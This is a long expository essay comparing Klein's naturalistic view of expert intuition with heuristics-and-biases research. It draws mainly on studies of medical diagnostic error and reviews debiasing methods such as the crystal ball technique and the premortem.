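After several years of discussion, Kahneman and Klein found that they agreed about most things. They both accepted Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition, in which a cue in the situation reminds an expert of something stored in memory that provides the answer. It follows that people can develop skilled intuition only if the environment contains valid cues, which have a stable relationship to what happens next, and they have had a good chance to learn them.

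Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, so the researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the signs they were using. Some signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the signs, and new nurses now learn them in training.

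Other professionals work where there is little to learn. If public information could reliably predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, since history depends on too many accidents for anyone to foresee it. But people can still learn from valid cues that leave the outcome uncertain. Practice improves a poker player's bets, for example, even though good players lose many hands.

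Learning the cues takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. In the early twentieth century, one physician often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. When they fell ill, each case seemed to confirm his skill. To discover his mistake, he would have had to leave some of these patients alone, or feel the tongues of patients he thought were safe.

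Kahneman and Klein's conditions also help with the problem of identifying experts. Naturalistic researchers usually rely on colleagues' opinions. If firefighters say that a fire would have spread less with X in charge than with Y, X counts as the expert. But if researchers choose experts for their record of success, it is hardly surprising that those experts succeed. The conditions avoid this circularity because researchers can check whether a job offers valid cues and good feedback without first knowing whether a particular judgement was right.

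### Expertise in one task but not another

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have what they call fractionated expertise, meaning they are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors are good at checking figures such as unpaid bills but may be much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell which companies will do well, but not whether their shares are cheap.

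In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants among the professions with real expertise. He listed stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those who performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Even skilled people can face a situation they have never had a chance to learn about. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their protection from heat.

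People can't easily tell when a problem falls outside their expertise, because an intuition based on long practice feels the same as one based on a rough heuristic. Confidence doesn't help much, because it depends largely on how well the information fits together, not on how reliable it is. An analyst with five reports that support the same conclusion will feel sure of it, even if all five came from the same unreliable informant.

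Kahneman and Klein had different professionals in mind. Kahneman was thinking of people such as psychotherapists and financial advisers, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements and therefore feel confident about long-term ones too. Klein's examples were engineers and weather forecasters, who face the consequences of their mistakes and often refuse to answer questions outside their field. Klein also thought that noticing when something is unusual is part of expertise. One fire officer ordered his crew out of a house because it was strangely hot and quiet and his water was having little effect. He could tell that this was not the kind of fire he had assumed, but he did not know what was wrong. He put his decision down to a "sixth sense". The floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving, because the real fire was in the basement.

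### What Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein both believed that most intuitive judgements are skilled and successful, but they had different hunches about how common the exceptions are. They agreed that a formula should decide who gets a personal loan, because few borrowers default and it is hard to tell which ones will. But when professionals resisted a formula or decision aid, Kahneman usually saw an obstacle to overcome, whereas Klein saw a reason to doubt the method. They also agreed on a few methods that combine expertise with a check on overconfidence, such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons.

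Kahneman and Klein said their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed stories about bureaucratic procedures that failed. Klein still recoiled from the word "bias", although the article he wrote with Kahneman concluded that no adequate account of professional judgement can neglect predictable errors. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Sources of Power*.

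Klein later repeated much of the concession in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (2015), accepting that the heuristics-and-biases view holds best where people have had no chance to become experts, because events are too unpredictable or feedback is too scarce. He adds that experts are not infallible, and that one sign of an expert is that they are still thinking about their last mistake. He still objects that researchers in the programme rely mainly on inexperienced subjects, try to debunk experts instead of learning from them, and focus too much on preventing errors and too little on gaining insight. The introduction to a 2020 interview with him, HEC Stories' *Critical Decisions 1 & 2*, suggests the stronger claim that biases may not even exist outside the laboratory, though these are the interviewer's words and not Klein's.

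### Students with puzzles, experts with memories

Each tradition has a fair complaint about the other's methods, though those methods overlap more than the complaints suggest. An experiment on students who are meeting a puzzle for the first time can't show what ten years of practice would do. The students have had neither practice nor feedback, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions we should not expect skilled intuition from them. But heuristics-and-biases researchers have also studied statisticians, judges and doctors, and naturalistic researchers have tested their ideas in laboratories and realistic simulators.

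Several features of the study of fire officers would tend to make their judgement look better than it was. All the officers had at least 12 years of experience, and people who were bad at the job may have left it or missed promotion before then. Some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could interview. The officers chose the incidents, and only 5 of the 32 involved a disappointing result. An officer who knows how a fire ended may also remember the clue that turned out to matter and forget the ones that misled him. The officers' accounts still revealed a way of deciding that laboratory researchers had largely missed.

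Not every experienced commander relies on recognition alone. Gigerenzer compares Klein's model with an account by Klaus Maurer, a former head of the Hamburg fire department. When Maurer arrives at a fire, he runs through a fixed list of nine dangers, including toxic fumes, explosion and collapse. The list is short enough to use in seconds, and with it he considers dangers he might not have thought of at first, a step that people with congruence bias leave out.

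A better test would record what experienced people and novices think about the same realistic cases before anyone knows the outcome. Tolcott's study of intelligence analysts came closer to this than the fireground interviews did, but it doesn't show that fire commanders would explain away contrary reports as the analysts did. A commander who is wrong about where a fire is burning may find out within a minute, whereas an analyst may wait days to learn what the enemy was planning. The enemy is also trying to mislead the analyst. Klein himself warned in his 1993 chapter that when people try to anticipate an enemy, relying on recognition can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception".

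## What do studies of medical diagnosis show?

Studies of medical diagnosis allow a fairer test than interviews with fire officers about past fires. Researchers can give many doctors the same patient's story, record what each asks and how they interpret the answers, and compare their conclusions with a confirmed diagnosis.

The two sides should expect different results. If biases are faulty reasoning, they should cause a large share of misdiagnoses, and even knowledgeable doctors should have them. If they are by-products of useful knowledge, a doctor's first idea should usually help, and mistakes should be most common when an illness doesn't look the way it normally does.

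The prediction about unusual cases is a weak test, because even a perfect reasoner would get many of them wrong. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms have disease A and 10 have disease B. A doctor who follows Bayes' rule and has no other information will diagnose A every time, and so will misdiagnose all ten patients with B without being biased.

### First impressions

In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka described how experienced physicians worked through cases. The physicians thought of possible diagnoses within minutes, sometimes within seconds, and used them to decide what to ask next, rather than collecting all the facts before looking for a diagnosis. With so many possible illnesses, it is hard to see how else they could have known where to start.

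Physicians' early ideas about a diagnosis are often right. Gruppen and two colleagues found in 1988 that primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases when they knew only the patient's main complaint. In a study by Groves and colleagues, family physicians gathered and interpreted information less accurately than trainees but were better at thinking of the right diagnosis and more accurate overall.

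These results fit Klein's account of expertise, in which experience mainly helps people to recognise what they are facing. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of medical teaching, describes a similar point that Christine McGuire made in a 1985 criticism. She doubted that a diagnosis that "pops" into a doctor's head is a real hypothesis, and thought it was more like matching a pattern. Either way, the doctor still has to decide whether and how to check it. Elstein's group found that physicians at this stage tended to treat uninformative findings as support for the diagnosis they favoured.

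### Choosing tests and reading the results

Doherty's group had found that students tend to ask only about the hypothesis they favour, and two later studies looked for the same habit in medicine. Kern and Doherty tested medical students in 1982, and Wolf, Gruppen and Billi tested newly qualified hospital doctors in 1985. In both studies, most participants did not consistently choose the figures they needed to compare two possible diseases. Doctors on a real ward may already know roughly how common a symptom such as fever is in other illnesses, so this habit probably does less harm there than in the experiments.

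Mendel and colleagues (2011) found the habit less widespread in a later experiment, described in *To Err is Human*, a review for hospital physicians by Mithoowani, Toma and colleagues. They asked 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students for a preliminary diagnosis, then let them look for more information. Only 13% of the psychiatrists and 25% of the students searched in a way that favoured their first diagnosis. Those who did were wrong more often, and their mistakes affected the treatment they chose.

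Doctors can also give too much weight to a finding that is little help in diagnosis. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) gave 55 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) short descriptions of patients. Some versions included symptoms that are typical of a disease but don't help to identify it. For example, people with Cushing's syndrome, a rare hormonal disorder, are often obese, but so are many people without it.

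The extra symptoms should not have made the disease seem more likely, but they multiplied the odds that residents gave it by 2.83, enough to raise a 20% chance to about 41%. Most of these residents had learned Bayes' rule at medical school, so learning the formula had not been enough to prevent congruence bias. But they had only 90 seconds to rate each patient, and might have done better with more time.

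In the same experiment, some residents first had to say how far they agreed that more than 95% of young women with severe weight loss have an overactive thyroid. Others considered the claim that fewer than one in 100 million do. Both claims are absurd, yet across the two cases that began with claims of this kind, residents' estimates of the odds of the disease were about twice as high when the claim made it seem likely.

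### The man with chest pain

In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) showed 84 family physicians the case of a 60-year-old former smoker with chest pain. The pain had started a week earlier while he was lifting a washing machine, and he thought he had pulled a muscle. The physicians could ask for as much further information as they liked. If they asked, they learned that the pain came on when he was gardening, stopped when he rested and was getting worse. It had also spread to his right arm, and his father had had a heart attack at 65. But his chest was tender to the touch, as it would be with an injured muscle.

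Of the 84 physicians, 47 diagnosed only a muscle problem, and 45 of them sent the patient home with painkillers. The other two took precautions in case it was his heart, so the researchers counted them with the 37 who included a heart problem in their diagnosis.

The two groups had looked for different things. In the heart group, 82% asked for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, compared with 37% of the muscle group. The muscle group was more likely to feel the patient's chest for tenderness (89% against 64%). It also asked for fewer pieces of information (16 against 20, on average) and finished sooner (6.5 minutes against 9).

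The researchers later took 52 of the physicians back through the case and asked what they had concluded from each answer. For each clue, the table shows how many of those who had asked about it recognised it as a sign of heart trouble.

| Clue | Heart group | Muscle group |
|---|---|---|
| Pain when gardening | 74% | 9% |
| Pain stops with rest | 80% | 23% |
| Pain getting worse | 90% | 17% |
| Pain spreads to the right arm | 38% | 4% |

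Physicians in the muscle group had an explanation for nearly everything about the patient's pain. They said it came on in the garden because he was using the injured muscle, and stopped when he rested the muscle. They thought the pain was getting worse because he kept aggravating the injury. One physician called gardening "work at rest" and thought it too gentle to bring on heart pain.

The diagnosis may have shaped how the physicians saw the clues, but they chose their own diagnoses, so the influence could have run the other way. Those who thought gardening too gentle, for example, could have diagnosed a muscle problem for that reason. The physicians also explained their decisions afterwards and may have been justifying them. Kostopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and rely partly on earlier experiments in which people's views of the evidence shifted before they reached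 a decision.

### Were the physicians making reasonable assumptions?

Nobody had told the physicians how hard the man worked in his garden, so those who assumed he didn't work very hard were filling a gap in their knowledge. Cohen would allow this assumption if they were prepared to drop it. But the physicians in the muscle group needed a separate explanation for each clue, and by Cohen's advice they should have noticed how many explanations they were using.

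An invented calculation shows how much difference the explanations could make. Suppose that a muscle problem is ten times as likely as a heart problem before the physician asks anything. The researchers identified nine important clues, of which six favoured the heart and three favoured the muscle. Suppose also that each clue changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 and that the clues are independent. The odds of a heart problem are then

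0.1 × 1.5⁶ / 1.5³ = 0.34

which is a probability of 25%. A physician who explained away all four clues in the table would have only two left in favour of the heart, and would put the probability at about 6%.

On these figures, a pulled muscle is the most likely diagnosis either way, so the physicians were not unreasonable to favour it. Of the 20 interviewed in the heart group, nine also thought a muscle problem more likely, but they still considered a heart problem because it could kill the patient. Even a 6% chance of a heart problem would be a good reason to investigate further.

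The muscle group may not have been especially sure of themselves either. On average, they rated their certainty in their diagnosis at 71 out of 100. If that is anything like a probability, they allowed a substantial chance of a heart problem and then acted as though there were none. This is a danger in assumption-based reasoning that Cohen's rules don't fully remove. Someone who treats a belief as true until it causes trouble may ignore a small chance that it is false, and here the first sign of trouble could have been a fatal heart attack.

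The study included family physicians with at least ten years in practice as well as trainees, and experience made no difference to which diagnosis they gave. This counts against Klein's claim that experienced people don't have biases at work, though family physicians may have had little chance to learn from such cases. A physician who sends a patient home may never hear that the patient later went to hospital.

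### Giving up a diagnosis too easily

During an operation, hesitating can do as much harm as sticking to a wrong diagnosis. Jenny Rudolph watched 39 anaesthesia residents deal with a simulated patient who developed a breathing problem. Some stuck to one diagnosis despite contrary signs. Others jumped between diagnoses without properly testing or treating any of them, which Rudolph called "diagnostic vagabonding". A few could hardly think of any diagnosis. The most successful approach was to act on one diagnosis and drop it if the treatment didn't work.

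*The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) uses these observations to build a computer model of how acting, interpreting the results and thinking of new diagnoses affect one another. An earlier summary of the work, *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, concludes that self-reinforcing processes are essential to solving such problems, although people usually regard them as harmful. Confidence in a diagnosis leads a doctor to act on it, and acting produces the information that shows whether it is right.

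Some stubbornness helps doctors test their diagnoses. Suppose a proper test takes three steps, and each of the first two has an even chance of turning up something puzzling, whatever the true cause. A doctor who changes diagnosis whenever something is puzzling will finish only a quarter of the tests they start.

This supports a limited form of Cohen's thesis, in which people keep an assumption long enough to find out whether it works. It doesn't excuse the residents who fixed on one diagnosis, because they had already seen that their treatment was failing. In *Into the big muddy and out again*, the dissertation that began this research, Rudolph attributed the failures to poor reflection and communication, not to weak technical knowledge.

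### Looking back at misdiagnoses

Experiments can show that doctors are capable of an error, but not how often they make it at work. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, therefore examined 100 real misdiagnoses found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety had injured the patient, and 33 patients had died. The researchers found faults in the doctor's thinking in 74% of the cases and problems with the organisation, such as poor communication, in 65%. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

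Many writers have used this study to argue that biases cause most misdiagnoses, but it looked only at misdiagnoses. To know whether faulty thinking leads to misdiagnosis, we also need to know how common faulty thinking is when the diagnosis is right.

In *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (2012), Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues asked experienced specialists to review the records of 247 patients with breathing difficulties in five Dutch hospitals, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The specialists noted every departure from good practice, however minor, that might have contributed to an error.

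| | Misdiagnosed | Not misdiagnosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fault | 28 | 135 | 163 |
| No fault | 6 | 78 | 84 |
| Total | 34 | 213 | 247 |

At least one fault appeared in 82% of the misdiagnosed cases and in 63% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, so finding a fault in a record is only weak evidence that the doctor got the diagnosis wrong. The number of faults is more informative, because misdiagnosed cases had 4.7 on average and the others had 1.9.

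The researchers asked the doctors about the faults and were able to classify 476 of them. In 58% of these, the doctor had acted deliberately without realising that the action was wrong. This category covers very different faults. One doctor had only just started work and didn't know that a sputum test is unreliable once a patient has taken antibiotics. Another, who may well have been biased, had overlooked a lung disease recorded in the patient's notes and said, "It seems like I focused on heart failure." A third had not tested for a blood clot in the lungs because "I already had a diagnosis for the patient".

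### How hindsight creates biases

People who review a case usually know how it ended. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much this affects the biases they see. They recruited 37 physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis and gave them eight deliberately ambiguous cases, each describing how a doctor had reached a diagnosis. The physicians chose from a list the biases they could see in each case. Half the cases each physician read had an ending that implied the diagnosis was right, and the other half had one that implied it was wrong.

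Physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

A bad outcome can be a good reason to suspect the thinking behind a decision, especially if one knows little about that thinking. But these physicians could read how the doctor had reached the diagnosis, and the evidence had left more than one diagnosis open. They could conclude from the ending that the doctor had been unlucky, but it gave them little reason to find twice as many biases.

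Premature closure is easy to see in hindsight. A doctor who diagnoses appendicitis in two minutes and stops considering other possibilities looks efficient if the diagnosis is right, but the same behaviour is called premature closure if it is wrong. The reviewers in the 2005 study knew that every case was a misdiagnosis, so they may have found more premature closure than reviewers who didn't know would have. Hindsight can even affect whether a case counts as a misdiagnosis. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that reviewers who know the right answer tend to think it was more obvious at the time than it was.

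Klein raised the same objection about the USS Vincennes, and here an experiment supports it. The experiment shows that reviewing past mistakes is a poor way to count biases, but it doesn't show that they are rare.

### Does a recent case mislead doctors?

Experimenters can avoid hindsight by creating the conditions for a bias themselves and measuring whether errors increase. In 2010, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues asked 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents to review cases that came with diagnoses. The residents then diagnosed new patients, some of whom had similar symptoms but a different disease. According to Mithoowani and colleagues, the second-year residents were less accurate on these similar-looking cases, as one would expect if the earlier disease came too easily to mind, which is called availability bias. First-year residents were less prone to it, perhaps because they had less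 experience to recall when they saw the earlier cases.

Remembering a recent case is often useful. If a doctor has seen three patients with measles this week, measles is probably going round, and the next patient with a rash is more likely than usual to have it. Brooks, Norman and Allen found in 1991 that seeing an example of a skin disease could help people recognise it later. The habit misled Mamede's residents because the experimenters had chosen new cases that resembled the old ones but had different causes.

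Although experience can make this bias worse, specific knowledge about diseases could protect against it. In a later experiment with 62 residents, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) measured how well each resident knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. They divided the residents into two equal groups by their scores. The table shows how often, in four cases, residents wrongly diagnosed a disease that resembled the right one.

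| | After recently seeing the similar disease | Without having seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who knew less | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Residents who knew more | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The recent case seemed to mislead only the residents who knew less. Both groups had been in practice for just over three years and spent about the same time on each case, so neither experience nor more careful thought explains the difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the increase from 0.61 to 0.97 was slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. The researchers also didn't assign knowledge at random, so the residents who knew more may have differed in other ways.

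These results suggest that the contrast between bias and ignorance is too simple. A doctor who knows only what is typical of each disease can't judge how well a finding distinguishes one disease from another, however carefully they reason. Apparent congruence bias may therefore sometimes reflect a lack of the knowledge needed to make this judgement.

### A misleading clue

In the most recent experiment of this kind, reported in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases. Some contained a striking but misleading detail, either at the beginning or at the end. In one case, a heavy drinker with pain in his upper abdomen had once had surgery for prostate cancer. He had cirrhosis, but the earlier surgery might lead students to think that the cancer had returned.

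| Misleading detail | Average accuracy | Misled by the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.44 |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |

(The figure of 13% in the first row is how often students gave the misleading diagnosis without having seen the detail.)

Students who saw the detail at the beginning read about 11% faster than those who never saw it. The researchers took this as a sign that the students had settled on a diagnosis and were paying less attention to the rest. However, they blamed the misleading information and the students' lack of knowledge, and did not think premature closure was itself a bias.

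Geoffrey Norman, who has studied doctors' reasoning for decades, questioned whether the students were biased at all. In *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) pointed out that only the experimenters knew the detail was misleading. A man who has had prostate cancer is more likely than other men to have cancer now, so a perfect Bayesian would also have moved towards that diagnosis.

Norman is right that the old operation should raise the odds of cancer, but the best diagnosis depends on how much it raises them. Suppose the other findings make cirrhosis six times as likely as cancer. If the operation multiplies the odds of cancer by four, cirrhosis is still the better diagnosis, but if it multiplies them by ten, cancer is. Students had to judge the size of this effect from what they knew, and most fourth-year students don't know much about it.

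Under Bayes' rule, the order of the facts should make no difference. Students were less accurate when the detail came first (11%) than when it came last (17%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The faster reading is better evidence that order had an effect. However, students were instructed to work as quickly as possible and told that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

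The misleading details also don't explain most of the mistakes. In cases without a misleading detail, average accuracy was only 27%, and students gave the misleading diagnosis 13% of the time. Most of the remaining answers were wrong, or only partly right, for some other reason.

### Do doctors lack knowledge or reason badly?

Norman is one of several researchers who think that knowledge matters more than bias in diagnosis. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues describe diagnosis as a combination of quick recall, based largely on experience, and slower use of formal knowledge. They consider knowledge central to both. On this view, doctors usually make a wrong diagnosis because they don't know enough about the right one.

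Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, is among the best-known defenders of the opposite view. In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) argue that doctors' cognitive failures come mainly from poor judgement and reasoning, and that medical schools should teach students about biases. They rely partly on the 2005 study of 100 misdiagnoses and on others that found few gaps in knowledge. *Clarifying the muddle*, a 2026 classification of biases in medicine, lists many expert guidelines that also treat biases as a primary cause of medical error.

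The case of the man with chest pain gives some support to both sides. Nearly all the interviewed physicians who asked whether the pain had spread misjudged the pain in his right arm or learned nothing from it, including most of those in the heart group. Several found it reassuring that it wasn't his left arm. They didn't know that heart pain can spread to the right. But they all knew that heart pain typically comes on with exertion and stops with rest. Most of the muscle group still learned nothing from hearing that this man's pain did the same, so more textbook knowledge would not have helped them there.

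If biases came mainly from thinking too fast, doctors in a hurry should make more mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Sherbino and colleagues found in 2012 that correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones, probably because doctors solve easy cases quickly. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, a 2025 study of emergency physicians, the framing of a case affected whether they thought of a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not. However, ALQahtani and colleagues found in 2016 that severe time pressure made novices less accurate.

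Error rates also differ greatly between specialties. Croskerry and colleagues put them at probably less than 5% in fields that rely on images, such as radiology and dermatology. Their figures are 10% to 15% for internal, emergency and family medicine, and about 45% for psychiatry. It seems unlikely that psychiatrists are so much more biased than radiologists. To explain the differences, Croskerry and colleagues themselves point to how clearly a disease shows itself and to psychiatry's lack of objective tests. Kahneman and Klein would say that psychiatrists have fewer valid cues to learn from.

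Studies also give some support to the prediction that mistakes cluster in unusual cases. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite several in which unusual symptoms made doctors more likely to miss a heart attack. But a review of autopsies on intensive care patients found a missed diagnosis in 28% of them, and the diseases missed most often were common ones. One reason is that they are common, but Croskerry and colleagues add that doctors had been concentrating on more complicated possibilities.

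### Do the biases change treatment?

Jay Christensen-Szalanski, who found that biases in medical diagnosis hardly affected treatment, argued that showing a bias exists is not enough. Decision theory helps to explain how a bias can make so little difference. A doctor should treat a patient if the probability of the disease is greater than

h / (h + b)

where b is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and h is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. A bias changes the decision only if it moves the doctor's estimate from one side of this threshold to the other.

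The doctor who explained away a clear chest X-ray still believed that her patient had about a 64% chance of pneumonia, when by Bayes' rule it was 31%. If antibiotics do nine times as much good to a patient with pneumonia as they do harm to one without it, she should prescribe them whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 10%. Both estimates are above that threshold, so her mistake doesn't change the prescription. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the threshold would be 50%, and the same mistake would lead her to treat when she shouldn't.

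Her mistake could still do harm if it stopped her from looking for another illness. The muscle group's painkillers were a sensible treatment for a pulled muscle, and the danger to the patient came from what the physicians didn't do. Their diagnosis strongly affected how they managed him, so Christensen-Szalanski's finding does not hold for every kind of case.

The Dutch hospital records fit his argument better. Specialists found faults in 163 of the 247 cases, but only 23 of those patients came to harm. The researchers looked at why other faults had not harmed anyone, and classified 72 of them. In 18, doctors found the right diagnosis in time. In 16, the treatment for the wrong disease also happened to help with the right one, and in 11 the patient was lucky. Another six faults were too minor to matter, and in 21 the researchers didn't know whether the patient had been harmed. The study covered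 faults of every kind, so we can't tell how many came from biases.

Even if few diagnostic errors do serious harm, the total can be large. Croskerry and colleagues cite a US government review which estimated that emergency departments make over 7 million diagnostic errors in 130 million visits a year. About 350,000 of these errors (roughly one error in 20, or one visit in 370) involve serious harm, including 250,000 deaths. So Fischhoff's warning that people have little chance to learn from errors that rarely do harm applies to doctors too.

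## Should training replace people's strategies or improve them?

Researchers who disagree about why the doctor explained away her patient's X-ray also disagree about how to train her. Those who think she reasoned badly would teach her some probability theory and how to guard against biases. Klein would rather she saw more patients and found out what was wrong with them, and Cohen would help her notice what she was assuming.

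Cohen objected to decision aids that make people replace their own methods with formal ones, because people may then lose the knowledge their methods draw on. He preferred to find out where a method goes wrong and guard against that. For example, many people choose a house by setting a top price and a minimum number of rooms, then eliminating every house that fails either test. In one of his 1993 chapters, Cohen pointed out that elimination does badly only when an option just fails one test and is outstanding in other ways. A formal aid would have the buyer score every house on every feature, while an aid in Cohen's spirit would let the buyer keep eliminating but show them the houses that only just failed.

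### Asking what else could be true

In his textbook *Thinking and Deciding*, Baron suggests asking, before doing a test, how likely a positive result is if the hypothesis is false. The doctor would have had to answer 75% for her blood test, not much less than the 90% she expected if the patient had pneumonia. She might then have seen that she would learn little from the test.

The question is hard to answer until she thinks about what else the patient might have, because "not pneumonia" alone predicts nothing. Baron therefore also advises people to think of alternatives first and then choose a test that distinguishes between them. His experiments give this some support, since people were more likely to consider the alternative when a question mentioned it.

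Teaching people the formula seems to be less effective. Phang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which students and physicians had the base rates, the likelihood ratios and a computer to do the calculations, and still often failed to reach accurate probabilities. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reported that people who learned to turn percentages into counts, such as 12 correct reports out of 29, remembered the method better weeks later than people who learned Bayes' rule as a formula. Both groups were held to the same standard, but counts are easier to work with.

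### The crystal ball

In Cohen's technique for finding other possibilities, an interviewer asks an analyst to imagine that an infallible crystal ball shows the analyst's conclusion is false, even though the evidence for it is true. The analyst has to explain how that could be. The interviewer then says that this explanation is false too and asks for another, and so on.

If the doctor tried this with her blood test, she might first suggest bronchitis. Told that it isn't bronchitis, she might suggest a kidney infection, and then an autoimmune disease. She would soon have the alternatives she needs to answer Baron's question. She could also try it on her excuse for the X-ray. If she asked why the X-ray is clear when the illness has had plenty of time to show, the obvious answer would be that she is wrong about pneumonia.

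Cohen reports that in interviews with Army intelligence officers, the crystal ball often produced many new ideas after direct questions had stopped working. One analyst gave a conclusion a probability of 1.0, then used the crystal ball to think of eight exceptions, to which the analyst gave an average probability of .31. If the exceptions are independent, the chance that none of them holds is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₈) ≤ (1 − 0.31)⁸ = 0.05

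The product is largest when all eight probabilities are equal, so it can be at most 5%. If the exceptions overlap completely, the figure could be as high as 69%. The conclusion might still be true when an exception holds, so its probability can be higher than either figure. If it were true half the time in those cases, and the exceptions were independent, its probability would be about 53%.

The analyst's two sets of answers conflict, but that doesn't show which is closer to the truth. People tend to judge a possibility more likely when they consider its parts separately than as a whole, so the eight estimates may be too high. The crystal-ball technique also has analysts assume that every conclusion is false, so they could produce exceptions to a true one just as readily. Cohen's interviews showed only that the technique gets people to think of more exceptions. A proper test would use conclusions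 that later proved true or false, and check whether the technique moved people's probabilities in the right direction.

Asking for too many exceptions may backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a nineteenth-century war could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten saw the real outcome as more predictable than those who had to list two did, apparently because they found ten hard to think of. An analyst who struggles to find a ninth exception might likewise decide that the conclusion must be safe.

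### Keeping track of assumptions

Cohen's team built these ideas into a computer program for intelligence analysts, the Self-Reconciling Evidential Database. An analyst enters a first interpretation of each piece of evidence, then the exceptions that could undermine that interpretation. Unless there is direct evidence for an exception, the program treats it as false until a problem arises with the interpretation.

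Suppose an informant says that a tank division is in the north. The analyst's firm belief in this is 60%, and the other 40% represents not knowing where the division is. To get on with her work, she assumes that the informant is right and counts all 100% towards the north. Then a satellite image seems to show the division in the south. The program calculates how strongly the two arguments conflict and how much each assumption contributes to the conflict. The analyst can stop counting the 40% towards the north, look for more information, think of new exceptions or even reduce the 60%.

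Cohen accepted that Bayes' rule could in principle do all this. But the analyst would have to say in advance how each part of one argument affected every part of the others, which would soon become unmanageable.

The program partly addresses the worry that people can always find another excuse, because it records their earlier ones. However, it can't help an analyst who sees a contradictory report as neutral and so doesn't enter it as a conflict.

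In the 1990s, Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson taught naval officers a similar method. The officers learned to build a story that explained the evidence, look for conflicts, examine the assumptions needed to explain them away, and plan in case they were wrong. Cohen and his colleagues reported that the trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more explanations for it. This shows that the officers learned what the course taught, but more accurate judgements would be stronger evidence that it was worth learning.

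### Klein's methods

Klein's premortem is roughly the crystal ball method applied to plans instead of conclusions. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. Because everyone has to give reasons, people who would not normally criticise a plan in front of their boss can do so.

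In both methods, people treat failure as a fact and explain it. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they took it as certain than when it was only possible. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010, using a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than students who listed its pros and cons. This was an improvement if the plan was poor, but a method that lowered confidence in every plan would have given the same result.

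Klein developed a form of scenario training called ShadowBox to build expertise more quickly. Trainees read about a difficult situation and, at several points, rank the options or the pieces of information they most want and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same items and why. In a 2016 evaluation, Klein and Joseph Borders found that, after training, members of the armed forces ranked options more like the experts did. This is useful if the experts have had the chance to learn valid cues, as firefighters and nurses have; otherwise, trainees may learn the experts' biases.

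### Considering the opposite

Warning people about bias, or urging them to be fair, is a simpler remedy. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried it in 1984 with the two studies of capital punishment from the 1979 experiment. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. Other students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students did not favour the study they agreed with, and did not report that their opinions had moved further apart.

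The second change is more clearly an improvement, because the two studies should have roughly cancelled each other out. The first may have gone too far. People sometimes have good reasons to trust one study more than another, and anyone who followed the instruction exactly would have to ignore those reasons.

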